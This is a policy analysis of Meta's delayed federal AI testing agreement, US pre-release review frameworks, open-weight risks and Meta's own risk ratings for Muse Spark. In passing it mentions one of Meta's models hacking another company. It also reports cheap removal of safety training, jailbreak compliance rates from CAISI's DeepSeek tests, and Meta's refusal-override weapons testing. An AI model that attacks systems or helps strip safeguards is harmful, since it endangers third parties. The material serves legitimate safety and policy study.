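Adam Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, called the administration's approach a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", as quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. He was speaking in August about the new framework under the June order, not the agreement Meta had been asked to sign. The institute's commentary on Fable 5 similarly describes the export controls as the mandatory preclearance that the order had ruled out. The Next Web's story on Meta called the reviews voluntary "at least in name".

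Officially, no developer needs permission to release a model. Under the June order, the review provisions cannot be read as a licensing requirement, and the Commerce Department described its contacts with companies such as Meta as routine. CSIS accepted that the order's provisions on sharing models were purely voluntary and doubted they would change much, because most major developers already had agreements with CAISI.

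However, the order's disclaimer protects companies less than it seems to, because it covers only the order's own section on new models. A later section preserves agencies' authority under other laws, and Commerce's export powers come from the 2018 act. The department could therefore block a model in June without contradicting the text Trump had signed ten days earlier, even if doing so contradicted its spirit.

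Kessler's answer to Bera is the best evidence for the critics, because Kessler was in charge of a compulsory power and presented it as the alternative to a voluntary process. The Anthropic case is weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic had a testing agreement and had let the government examine Fable 5 before release, so Commerce was not punishing it for refusing review. According to Sacks, Anthropic had refused a request to fix or withdraw a model already on the market. A company in Meta's position could reasonably have concluded that signing would not protect it from the same treatment.

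"De facto licensing" fairly describes Fable 5's situation between 12 and 30 June, when Anthropic needed a license to offer the model to foreigners, but not Meta's situation that month. Meta had released Muse Spark in April without a testing agreement, and the model was still available when the Times reported that officials were pressing the company to sign one.

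## Why had Meta not signed?

The only reason Meta gave in June 2026 was that it was still working through details, which it did not specify. The New York Times's unnamed sources did not explain the delay either. Any fuller answer has to be inferred from what Meta did before and afterwards.

Four explanations are worth testing. Meta may have only just built a model worth reviewing, objected to particular terms, wanted to keep its open-weight releases free of review, or disliked outside rules in general. More than one could be true, and nobody with knowledge of the talks has publicly given any of them as Meta's reason.

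### The reason Meta gave

Taken at face value, Meta's statement means the two sides agreed on the principle and were negotiating the text. Mickle and colleagues' sources described talks about "how to proceed", which is broader than details and could include which models Meta would send or whether it should wait for the new federal framework.

One person involved in preparing the reviews under the June order told the Times that it was unclear who would lead them and what standards the models would have to meet. The dispute over who would lead began before the order. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) relayed a Washington Post account from May that Commerce wanted to keep its lead in testing models while the intelligence agencies competed for the job. Kahn added that CAISI's experts did not necessarily have the security agencies' classified information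 or advanced hacking expertise. A lawyer at Meta could reasonably have asked whether a memorandum with CAISI would still matter by August, and whether the NSA would want to test the same model again.

Google, Microsoft and xAI signed during this dispute, so it did not rule out an agreement, but they had finished by 5 May. In the seven weeks between their announcement and the Times report, Trump called off one executive order and signed another, and the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models offline. Of the six companies, only Meta still had no agreement during that time, so its negotiators had more to ask about in mid-June than Google's had in April.

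CAISI may have caused some of the delay, since it was a small office that had trouble keeping a director and had just reached three new agreements. But officials were pressing Meta by email, so the company was probably not waiting for them to send a draft.

The executives who could have explained the delay talked about other subjects. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, spoke at a Politico event in Washington in June and took a question about Trump's idea that the government should own part of the leading AI companies. Politico's *Meta not focused on Trump’s idea for government ownership of AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that Meta had found "quite a good partner" in the White House on policies to help the US compete with China, but it quotes nothing from him about testing.

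Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, seems to have said nothing publicly about the agreement either. But Scale AI, the company he ran before joining Meta, announced in February 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, had approved it as an outside evaluator of AI models. He is therefore unlikely to object to federal testing in principle.

### Had Meta only just built a model worth testing?

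Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, was its first closed flagship model and its first model in some time to come close to the leading ones. Before then, the government had less reason to ask for Meta's models, and Meta had less reason to offer them. On this explanation, Meta was not holding out but had started talks late, around the time of the launch.

The reporting on the launch fits this fairly well. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* describes a model that a new team built in nine months and that Meta considered a major upgrade over its predecessor, Llama 4. A Meta executive told Axios that Muse Spark was competitive at certain tasks but not a new state of the art, and Meta acknowledged that it lagged in coding. That weakness matters because officials worried most about hacking, and finding flaws in software takes many of the same skills as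 writing it. Anthropic announced Mythos the same week. If CAISI's staff had to choose which company to pursue that month, Meta would not have been near the top of the list.

The Times report came less than three months after the launch, which is a short time to open talks, agree on terms and get a contract through a very large company's lawyers.

However, the quality of a company's models poorly predicts when it reached an agreement. Google is the main counterexample. It had offered some of the world's best models for years, but NIST announced no agreement with it until May 2026. Microsoft signed at the same time without a leading model of its own.

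It also shouldn't matter much that Meta's earlier models were open-weight. Such models can't be recalled once released, which is a reason to test them early. Meta's Llama models were among the strongest open-weight models in the summer of 2024, when the institute was signing its first two agreements. They would have been worth testing then, but nobody has reported whether the institute asked to test them.

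Timing is a good explanation for why Meta had no agreement in, say, January 2026. It is a weaker explanation for why three other latecomers finished before Meta did, although a seven-week gap may not need much explanation. Neither side has published the date the talks began, which would largely settle the question.

### Did Meta object to the terms?

Meta may have objected to particular clauses. That would fit its statement well and explain how it could sincerely want to sign but still not do so. The draft Meta was discussing is not public, but known details of the other agreements suggest that the likely points of disagreement were confidentiality, access to versions with reduced safeguards, and launch delays.

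The Next Web suggested the first of these the day after the Times report, writing that a company spending so heavily on AI had reasons to keep its newest architectures secret. It also mentioned a breach that had put Meta's training secrets at risk. This was the outlet's own reasoning and didn't come from a source at Meta. A recent breach probably would make a company stricter about access, and CAISI works with people from more than ten agencies. But testers can do much of their work by sending prompts to a model that stays on the developer's servers, which reveals little about how the developer built it. Google also signed the agreement, although it has at least as many secrets to protect.

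Supplying models with reduced safeguards is less likely to have been a sticking point for Meta than for almost any other developer. NIST had said that other companies often supply such versions. Meta had also spent years publishing the weights of its Llama models, so anyone who downloaded them could remove the safeguards. Muse Spark is more capable, and Meta had chosen not to publish it, so the company may have become more careful. Even so, it would be odd for Meta to refuse a few government testers the kind of access it had given the public to its earlier models.

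Delay is a more plausible reason, because Meta was releasing models quickly. Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, reported the launch of Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July, 16 days after the Times story. Muse Spark 1.2 was on the market by 10 August (Fortune, 2026), at most 32 days after version 1.1. If the government had wanted a month to test each version, testing would have taken up nearly all of that time. Meta must also have been close to finishing version 1.1 during the June talks, so an agreement signed that month might have applied to it almost immediately.

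Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, objects to delays of that length. On 10 August, Meta published his essay on AI, *The Future is for Everyone*. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) quotes his warning that any policy slowing American releases, "even by a month", could endanger the country's lead. He may have chosen a month because of the 30-day window in the June order, or simply as an example of a short delay. Lee's Bloomberg column, *Don't buy Zuckerberg's 'good guy of AI' act* (2026), takes the warning to cover both oversight of new models and obstacles to building data centers. Zuckerberg proposed "collaboration" instead, which Lee read as a way to keep everything on the companies' terms.

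The 30-day period comes from the order, not from CAISI's agreements. The 2024 wording of those agreements covered "major new models", which might exclude an update like Muse Spark 1.1. Google and OpenAI also release models often. Zuckerberg's essay is good evidence that Meta would dislike a compulsory wait, but weaker evidence that it was resisting CAISI's agreement, which apparently didn't include one.

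Meta might also have worried about how the rest of the government would use CAISI's findings, given Anthropic's experience. After Anthropic shared Mythos with the government, the White House blocked the company from giving the model to more companies, according to press reports that Kahn cited in May. In June, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5, a model it had helped to test. Meta's lawyers, still negotiating, might well have asked for limits on how other agencies could use the results.

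But such a clause would not have ruled out export controls, because the findings that set off the Fable 5 dispute came from Amazon, not CAISI. Nobody has reported that Meta asked for such a clause.

A dispute over terms is probably the most natural reading of "working through the details", but the evidence doesn't point to a particular term. An objection to delay has the most support, but it comes from an essay about policy in general that Zuckerberg published seven weeks later.

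### Did Meta want to keep open-weight releases out of review?

Testing before release is a bigger commitment for a company that plans to publish a model's weights. If testers find a serious problem in a closed model, its developer can launch anyway and add a filter later. A developer that publishes weights can't fix the problem this way after release, so an alarming result puts it under much more pressure to cancel. Meta might therefore have been willing to submit its closed models while trying to exclude the open ones, and the main issue in the talks would then have been which models the agreement covered.

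Meta was planning open-weight releases. Axios reported in April that Meta planned to release a version of Muse Spark under an open-source license. In August Zuckerberg announced the open-weight model Muse Glimmer and promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Meta was very likely developing Muse Glimmer during the June talks, so how the agreement treated open weights would have been a practical question for its negotiators.

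Zuckerberg also complained in his essay about rules that hold open models back, writing that making American ones the best in the world "requires removing the hurdles" to their competing, Fortune reported. Federal testing could be one of those hurdles, but Lee picked out a different one. In Lee's account, Zuckerberg wanted developers to be free to use distillation, which some AI companies strongly oppose. CAISI's agreement has no obvious bearing on that dispute between developers.

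Several companies that had signed also release open-weight models. Google publishes Gemma, Microsoft publishes Phi, and OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, a year after its first agreement with the institute. Either their agreements exclude these models or the companies find the testing acceptable. Meta could presumably have gotten the same terms.

Meta's behavior in August also counts against this explanation. On 4 August the company attended a White House meeting about the new review framework under the June order, and the companies there agreed to the framework, according to Fortune (2026). Six days later Zuckerberg announced the return to open weights. The framework is unpublished and may be lenient toward open models, but Meta evidently did not think agreeing to federal review would prevent it from publishing weights.

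The agreement's scope may well have been among the details under discussion. But there is little evidence that Meta delayed mainly to protect its open models, particularly since the flagship model it was offering in June was closed.

### Does Meta resist outside rules in general?

Meta has a reputation for fighting regulation, but its record only partly supports the idea that its signature was missing in June because it opposed outside rules on principle. A company with that view would probably turn down voluntary schemes as well as binding laws, and would stay out after its rivals had joined. Meta has done this once, in Europe, but on two earlier occasions it signed up along with most of the industry.

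| Company | White House commitments, July 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | EU code of practice, summer 2025 | Testing agreement by 23 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, first signed August 2024 |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, first signed August 2024 |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, announced May 2026 |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, announced May 2026 |
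| xAI | No | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes, announced May 2026 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | No |

#### The commitments it signed

In July 2023 Meta and six other companies voluntarily promised the Biden White House, among other things, to have a third party test AI systems before their release. Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI*, an NPR story, noted that there was no clear plan for who would do the testing and no exact outline of how the White House would hold the companies to their word. The third party did not have to be the government, so Meta could keep this promise without dealing with CAISI.

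The Seoul commitments, which sixteen companies made at an international summit in May 2024, went further. Meta and the others promised to publish frameworks defining the thresholds at which risks from their models would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Meta published its framework in February 2025. The companies also agreed to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", including by their home governments. Meta had therefore accepted the idea of government evaluation in writing two years before the Times report, though the loose wording committed it to very little.

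These promises are only modest evidence of goodwill, because they were easy to make. A company can sign a list of principles and decide later how to interpret them, but a testing agreement requires it to give an outside body access to an unreleased model.

#### The European refusal

The code of practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law. On 18 July 2025, eight days after the European Commission published the code, Kaplan announced on LinkedIn that Meta would not sign. He wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He objected that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the Act's scope. He also warned that it would hold back the development of advanced models in Europe and hurt companies that wanted to build on them.

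All five companies that had testing agreements in June 2026 signed at least the safety chapter of the European code, while Meta signed none of it. This is the best evidence for the fourth explanation, because it shows that Meta was prepared to be the only large American developer outside a scheme and to put up with the publicity.

But Meta rejected the European code within days and gave its reasons publicly, whereas in June 2026 it said it hoped to sign the American agreement. Kaplan's objections to the code do not apply well to CAISI's agreement, since the code interprets a law that carries large fines and no comparable American law backed the agreement. The code also has a chapter on copyright, which was the subject of lawsuits Meta was fighting and which CAISI's testing does not cover.

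#### Political spending and lobbying

Meta has spent heavily to oppose AI rules. In August and September 2025 it launched two super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. One was for California, and the other, the American Technology Excellence Project, was for state races around the country. Meta planned to spend tens of millions of dollars on each to support candidates of either party who favored light AI regulation.

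This spending targeted state laws, and a company can oppose those while cooperating with a federal testing office. OpenAI, for example, has had a testing agreement since 2024, and its president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor to Leading the Future, another super PAC that campaigns against strict AI rules.

On 21 May 2026, Trump rejected a draft order on voluntary testing. The Washington Post reported that last-minute calls from Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks had persuaded him to drop it, according to *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026). Meta disputed this and said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only after the cancellation. Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, also denied the report.

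Meta's denial, as Pigman reports it, covers only the timing of one conversation. Semafor, citing people familiar with the matter, also named Zuckerberg among those who persuaded the White House to call off the order, and described appeals to officials at the National Economic Council and staff in the vice president's office. Both accounts could be right if Meta lobbied the staff and Zuckerberg spoke to Trump later. Two outlets reported his involvement from unnamed sources, so it is fairly likely that he played some role, though they may have spoken to the same people. Neither Pigman nor Semafor reports what Zuckerberg's objections were. Sacks feared that the voluntary process would become mandatory, and someone who shared that fear could have had the same worry about an agreement with CAISI.

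Musk's case suggests that someone could oppose the order and still sign with CAISI. The same reports said he helped to stop the order, yet xAI had announced its testing agreement with CAISI 16 days earlier. If the reports are false, Meta's supposed lobbying can't be used as evidence either.

Zuckerberg approached Trump again in the week of 17 August, when he phoned with concerns about a national AI regulator, according to a Politico report relayed in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026). By early September the White House was considering two models: a body funded by the companies it oversaw, like the one that polices American stockbrokers, and a voluntary ratings scheme like the one for films. Constantin saw the call as part of a pattern in which proposals for binding review become voluntary after contact from the industry.

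His essay from the week before helps explain the call. Zuckerberg told Axios that he worried more about centralization than about "any of the specific risks others are talking about", and he counted control by a single government as a form of centralization. CAISI tests for some of those specific risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Someone with Zuckerberg's priorities would probably value the testing less than Anthropic does and be in less of a hurry to arrange it. An embarrassing incident had not changed his mind. Chan and Ortutay (2026) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay appeared days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company.

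#### What Meta accepted afterwards

Meta was willing to accept some outside checks, as its actions in the second half of 2026 show. It agreed to the review framework in August. In his essay, Zuckerberg said Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether releases met them. After visiting the White House in September, he backed stronger checks by companies on their own models, according to *Глава Meta поддержал усиление самостоятельных проверок ИИ компаниями* (2026), a report by the Russian business news agency ПРАЙМ. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta was among six companies that agreed in December to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month.

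Most of these arrangements leave the companies in charge, so they are consistent with a preference for self-regulation. They are also imperfect evidence of Meta's position in June, because pressure on every developer grew over the summer and that position may have changed. Still, the August framework gives the government a way to review models before release, and Meta accepted it only six weeks after the Times described the company's talks with Commerce as uncertain.

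Meta was also only seven weeks behind Google, Microsoft and xAI, a delay that is hard to treat as a long campaign of resistance. Its distrust of regulators may have made it negotiate more slowly and demand more during that time. But in the United States, Meta has fought binding rules while signing voluntary ones, and CAISI's agreement was voluntary.

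## How do Meta's open and closed models bear on review?

Testing before release matters most for an open-weight model, because the developer can't take the weights back once people have downloaded them. Even so, the review framework that the White House finished in August 2026 covers only closed models. Meta's flagship was closed in June, when officials were pressing the company, but in October Meta published the weights of an 816-billion-parameter successor, which therefore falls outside the framework.

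### From Llama to Muse Spark

Meta became known in AI for Llama, a series of open-weight models. It gave the first one to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone leaked the weights online about a week later. From Llama 2 in July 2023 to Llama 4 in April 2025, Meta published the weights itself. Meta calls these models open source, which critics dispute because its licenses restrict some uses and it keeps the training data private. That dispute matters little to a safety review, where the main question is whether outsiders can get the weights.

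Zuckerberg made the case for this policy in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that developers could adapt an open model to their needs without depending on one supplier, and that Meta could afford to give its models away because its business did not rely on selling access to them. He also expected open models to be safer, since many people could examine them, and he doubted that closing models would keep them from China, since spies could steal the weights.

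Zuckerberg gave a broader version of the safety argument in the essay Meta published in August 2026. He argued that if only one person had a superhuman hacking system, they could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, everyone could use it to strengthen their own defenses. He added that defenders have more computing power than criminals and so can get more out of the same model.

Between the two essays, Zuckerberg sounded more cautious. In his July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that AI beyond human ability would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Fortune (2025) read this as a caveat from someone who had long presented Meta as the champion of open AI, especially against OpenAI and Google. The same letter said Meta should share the benefits as widely as possible, so it was not quite a reversal.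 It left Meta free to release a model openly or keep it closed.

Safety was probably not the only reason for the change. After Llama 4 flopped, Meta spent $14.3 billion on a stake in Scale AI and reportedly offered some researchers hundreds of millions of dollars (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). Having spent so much to build a better model, Meta had a commercial reason not to give it to competitors.

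The result was Muse Spark, which Meta announced on 8 April 2026 in *Introducing Muse Spark*. At launch, only a few partners with a private preview could use it outside Meta's own apps. Kahn considered it even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, which any developer can build on. Meta did not disclose the model's size, architecture or training data. *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, called the change a significant loss for developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama.

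Meta promised from the first day that open models would return, but reports differ on what it promised. Axios reported that Meta planned to release an open version of Muse Spark itself. Kahn wrote that Meta's blog post said only that the company hoped to open future versions. According to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that the Muse family would include "new open source models". None of the three accounts gives a date. When CAISI was negotiating with Meta in June, the company's flagship was closed and it had only a loose intention to release a related open model.

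### What Meta released next

| Model | Release | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Open-weight, 30 billion parameters |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | Closed |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October | Closed |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | Open-weight, 816 billion parameters |

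Muse Glimmer was the first open model of the new family. According to the technology site Verdict, Meta trained it partly on the outputs of Muse Spark. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reported that Muse Glimmer was small enough to run on a laptop. Its Apache 2.0 license lets anyone alter the model and sell products based on it. Hugging Face, a site where many developers download open models, recommended it for private work such as analyzing documents in *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026).

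Meta's promise that day to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 was a much bigger step. In *Meta Reopens Its Models*, the analyst Patience (2026) pointed out that Meta had launched the model with closed weights only five days earlier. Patience saw the policy mainly as a way to get Meta's AI onto hardware that Meta does not control.

The "coming weeks" that Axios reported lasted 66 days. Meta released Muse Wonder, its most capable model so far, on 12 October. Constantin (2026) wrote that day in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta's openness varied by model size, with a small model open and the flagship closed. Meta had not said whether it would publish Muse Wonder's weights and had not decided whether to publish those of Muse Spark 1.3.

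That description was out of date within three days. Meta offered the weights of a very large model built for long programming and agent tasks in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as the model Meta had launched in August. Meta now seems to divide its open and closed models more by age. It keeps its newest models closed and has opened one that was about ten weeks old and had two successors. One case is weak evidence of a policy, but if Meta continues this way, every flagship it launches could later become open-weight.

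### How openness changes the value of a review

The developer of a closed model can add a filter, retrain the model, ban a user or shut it down. None of these measures affects a downloaded copy of an open model, and the downloader can train away the refusals that the developer built into the weights.

This kind of retraining can be cheap. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues reported undoing the safety training of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200, without much harm to its other abilities. Honest users need the same techniques to adapt a model to their work, so a developer can hardly withhold them. PyTorch advertised tools for retraining Muse Spark Open on the day it came out. Meta wrote that it had given the model extra safety training because the weights were open, and that the safeguards tested well. Such training should stop a casual user from getting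 dangerous answers, but it offers much less protection against someone who sets out to remove it.

This matters for the timing of a review, as a hypothetical case shows. A developer gives the government a finished model on 1 September for a 30-day review and plans to release it on 1 October. On day 20, testers find that the model can write working attacks on a program that many hospitals use, and that simply rewording a request gets around its refusals.

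If the model is closed, the developer has ten days to build a filter for such requests. The model may launch a little late. The filter doesn't have to be perfect, because the developer can keep improving it after launch. Meanwhile, the government can warn the company that makes the hospital software.

If the developer plans to publish the weights, a filter won't help. The developer could try to remove the ability from the model, but that is difficult without making the model worse at ordinary programming. More realistically, it could wait until hospitals have updated their software, or release the model only in closed form. All of these options are still available on day 20, though each is a greater burden than a filter and ten days is not long to decide.

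Now suppose there was no review, and a researcher finds the same flaw on 31 October, 30 days after release. The developer of the closed model can block the requests or take the model offline, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. If that takes two days, attackers will have had about 32 days to use the flaw, and the developer can search its records for people who did.

The developer of the open-weight model can delete the download page and publish a corrected version. Most honest users will probably switch to it, but an attacker has no reason to, and the developer has no record of what people did with their copies. The danger lasts until every hospital has updated its software, which could take years.

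In this example, the review prevents about a month of exposure for the closed model and an indefinite period for the open one. The difference would be larger for a model that gave real help with a pathogen, because no software update would end that danger. Zuckerberg proposed in August that if harmful examples of biological misuse begin to appear, "we should adjust our strategy". That plan is workable for a closed model, whose developer can act on the first bad case, but an open-weight model would already be on other people's computers by then.

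The contrast between open and closed models is less sharp in practice. If thieves steal a closed model's weights, its developer loses control of it too. Muse Spark Open is also so large that it is hard to run at home. Meta describes a setup of two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each, which few people own. Many users will instead reach the model through hosting companies such as Together AI or Groq, which can filter requests and cut off customers. However, a hostile government or a well-funded criminal group could easily afford the hardware. Muse Glimmer runs on a laptop, but it is much smaller.

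Openness can also help people find and fix flaws. Zuckerberg's essay compares open models with open-source software, which he considers more secure because more people look for mistakes and everyone can upgrade. He mentions that Hugging Face used widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities during a recent security incident. The comparison works well for finding flaws, since outsiders can test open weights far more freely than a closed model. It works less well for upgrades. People running a web server want the version that fixes a security hole, but attackers will want to keep an old model if the new version no longer helps them.

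### What the August framework leaves out

The August framework is narrower than the June order in that it excludes open models. It defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, according to sources who described the unpublished document for Axios' *Scoop*. It also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. A source who knew about the White House briefing gave Nolan a similar account.

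The statement about restrictions changes little, because a voluntary review could not restrict a published model. The definition matters more, because it excludes open models from review before release, when a review could still prevent harm.

Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open are outside the framework. Meta's closed Muse models could fall under it if they are capable enough, but Axios' sources said the document does not clearly define "state of the art" or a national security risk. The first Muse Spark might not have qualified, since Meta itself did not consider it a new state of the art. By September, Alexandr Wang was calling Muse Spark 1.3 "very competitive with frontier models", according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Muse Wonder is more likely to qualify than either. Wang said it matched ChatGPT and Claude at coding and at financial and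 legal work, although Constantin noted that Meta published no benchmarks to support this. The government's benchmarking is classified, so outsiders may never learn whether a Meta model met the threshold.

Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model on 5 August, the day after the White House went through the framework with the companies, and opened it ten weeks later. If Meta does the same with a future flagship, the government could review the closed version first and learn a good deal, but not everything, about the open one. Testers might accept a risk in a closed model because the developer can watch for misuse and respond, but find the same risk unacceptable in a model that anyone can download. The weights may also differ, since Meta described extra safety training for Muse Spark Open. None of the accounts of the framework mentions a second review when a developer opens a closed model.

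A developer that publishes a model's weights from the start would face no review under the framework. This makes little difference to developers that want to avoid review, because it is voluntary and they can already decline it. But it does mean that a developer can cooperate fully with the framework and still publish a powerful open model that no government tester has seen.

The exclusion doesn't extend to CAISI's testing agreements. NIST's public descriptions of those agreements don't limit them to closed models. The exclusion also can't explain why Meta had not signed by June, because the framework was still weeks from completion.

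In his August essay, Zuckerberg proposed a different schedule that could in principle cover open models too. Leading developers would give the government checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, and provide engineers to help fix security holes. He preferred this to a "rigid process and review timeline". Six days earlier, officials had encouraged companies to do nearly the opposite and share models as close to public release as possible, Axios reported.

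Early access helps with an open-weight release because a developer that learns of a dangerous ability halfway through training has months, rather than ten days, to change the training or decide to keep the model closed. But a model can gain abilities late in training, so a checkpoint might pass tests that the finished model would fail. The safest schedule for open weights would test both an early checkpoint and the final version. Zuckerberg's proposal does not distinguish open models from closed ones, and he did not say whether Meta would submit checkpoints of models it planned to publish.

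### Should open models be exempt?

The best argument for the exclusion is that developers much smaller than Meta, such as a university group or volunteers in several countries who share unfinished versions as they work, could hardly meet the framework's conditions. During the review, the framework calls for high-security storage, detailed logs of who uses the model and limits on employees' access to it. Nolan reported a related argument, that companies trying to catch up with the leaders will face fewer obstacles if their open models are exempt.

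Timing is also an argument against reviewing open models. If the best open models trail the best closed ones by some months, the government will usually have seen a given level of hacking skill in a closed model before anyone can download an open model that has it. Defenders can use those months to prepare. Reviewing the open model would then delay its release, and officials would learn little new. This argument is fairly strong for cyberattacks, because defenders can patch software in advance. It is weaker for biological weapons, and it fails if an open model takes the lead.

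Competition with China is another reason. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites researchers who say China's embrace of open-weight models is closing its gap in ability with the United States. A review that delayed only American open models would help Chinese ones spread. Zuckerberg made the same point about American releases in general when he warned of month-long delays.

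Critics counter that the exclusion leaves out the open-weight models from China's Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which Nolan says worry Washington most. That is true, but including open models would probably not have brought these under review, because Chinese companies are unlikely to give the NSA their unreleased models under a voluntary American framework.

The exclusion of American open models is a more serious problem, because their developers might well have agreed to take part. The exclusion also isn't needed to protect small developers. The framework already covers only state-of-the-art models that pose national security risks, so most university projects and startups would be exempt anyway. The exclusion matters only for open models powerful enough to qualify otherwise, and a flaw in one of those would do the most lasting damage. Defenders of the exclusion could reply that "state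 of the art" has no clear definition, so a small developer can rely on a blanket exemption more easily than on an official's interpretation. A clear capability threshold would solve that problem while keeping the most powerful open models in the review.

The exemption may not help the companies it spares. Some people told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that look "government-approved" to open ones that no official has examined. A hospital could easily treat the absence of a review as a warning, even though the exemption was meant to give developers more freedom. Companies that work with open weights didn't know whether they could volunteer their models, so they might have no way to earn the same approval. Meta is better placed than companies that make only open models, because it can also offer customers a closed Muse model.

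### Testing weights that are already public

CAISI can test an open-weight model after release without the developer's agreement, because anyone can download the weights. In the fall of 2025 it published an evaluation of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with which it had no testing agreement. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure of them complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

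Open weights give CAISI better access in some ways than an agreement gives it to a closed model. CAISI can remove the safeguards itself instead of asking the developer for an unguarded version, and it can repeat a test on the same weights a year later. It has had this access to Muse Spark Open since 15 October, without Meta having to sign the agreement. Muse Wonder is closed, so CAISI would need Meta's help to test it without its safeguards.

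But a test of published weights comes too late to stop the release. Users can still learn of the risks from the results, and defenders can use them to decide which software to patch first. If CAISI found in November that Muse Spark Open could write the hospital software attack described above, Meta could no longer delay the model or keep it closed. A testing agreement that covered open models would give CAISI the chance to discover this capability while Meta could still do either.

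## What did Meta test itself, and what could federal review add?

Meta tested Muse Spark at length before releasing it in April 2026, with help from outside firms but without an agreement with CAISI. It concluded that the model might help someone make a chemical or biological weapon without safeguards, but that the safeguards reduced this risk to an acceptable level. Meta set the pass marks, chose the outside testers and made the final decision. Federal testers could have checked Meta's judgment and contributed secret knowledge about weapons, but they could not have overruled the company.

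### How Meta rates a model

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets the company's rules for its most capable models. The current version dates from 7 April 2026, the day before Muse Spark came out. It covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and large-scale fraud, and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, change, contain or shut down an AI system and have no feasible way to regain that ability.

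In each area, Meta's staff and outside experts write threat scenarios, such as a small group with little training managing complex laboratory work. Testers then judge whether the model, usually in a version without safeguards, could "substantially contribute" to one. Meta rates the model high risk if releasing it could do so. It rates the model critical if merely continuing to develop it could contribute, or if the model would be the essential factor in an attack and no safeguard would help. Any other model is "moderate or lower". Meta may release a high-risk model only after adding safeguards and showing that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower, so the same model can be rated high without safeguards and moderate or lower with them.

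The previous version, from February 2025, had the instruction "Do not release" for high-risk models. The new one replaces this with "Deploy with mitigations". It also makes the high rating easier to reach, since that rating used to depend mainly on whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. The timing looks convenient, because Meta rated Muse Spark high risk in one area and released it a day after changing the rule. But the change may have made little practical difference, since under the old rules Meta could presumably also have added safeguards, rated the model again and released it.

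Meta's Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, gives final approval and supervises the director responsible for the risk assessments. He also leads the development of the Muse models, so he has a stake in launching the models whose safety he judges.

### The chemical and biological rating

On launch day, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced "strong safeguards across all the risk categories we measured" but did not mention that the company had rated the model high risk without those safeguards. That rating appears in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, 20 days after the launch.

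Some of the tests measured scientific knowledge and the ability to troubleshoot laboratory problems. On virology and molecular biology questions, Muse Spark scored well above human experts and about the same as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These scores are hard to interpret because honest researchers and attackers need the same skills.

Meta worked with the AI company Faculty to test Muse Spark on 44 tasks that would normally hold an attacker back, from producing a dangerous substance to avoiding capture afterwards. Because the questions were sensitive, Meta ran them on isolated computers. It overrode the model's refusals and had another AI model mark the answers against scoring guides written by experts. An answer that earned at least half the available points counted as "possibly enabling". Muse Spark reached that level on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological tasks and 12 of 13 operational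 tasks, such as planning. It had no internet access or other tools, and would probably have done better with them.

An open-weight model that Meta did not name reached the same level on 8, 9 and 12 of these tasks. An attacker could therefore already get similar help elsewhere, so Muse Spark adds less danger than its rating suggests. The experts also disagreed about how to design some tasks and what score would amount to real help for an attacker. Meta therefore concluded only that it could not rule out that Muse Spark without safeguards would contribute substantially to an attack.

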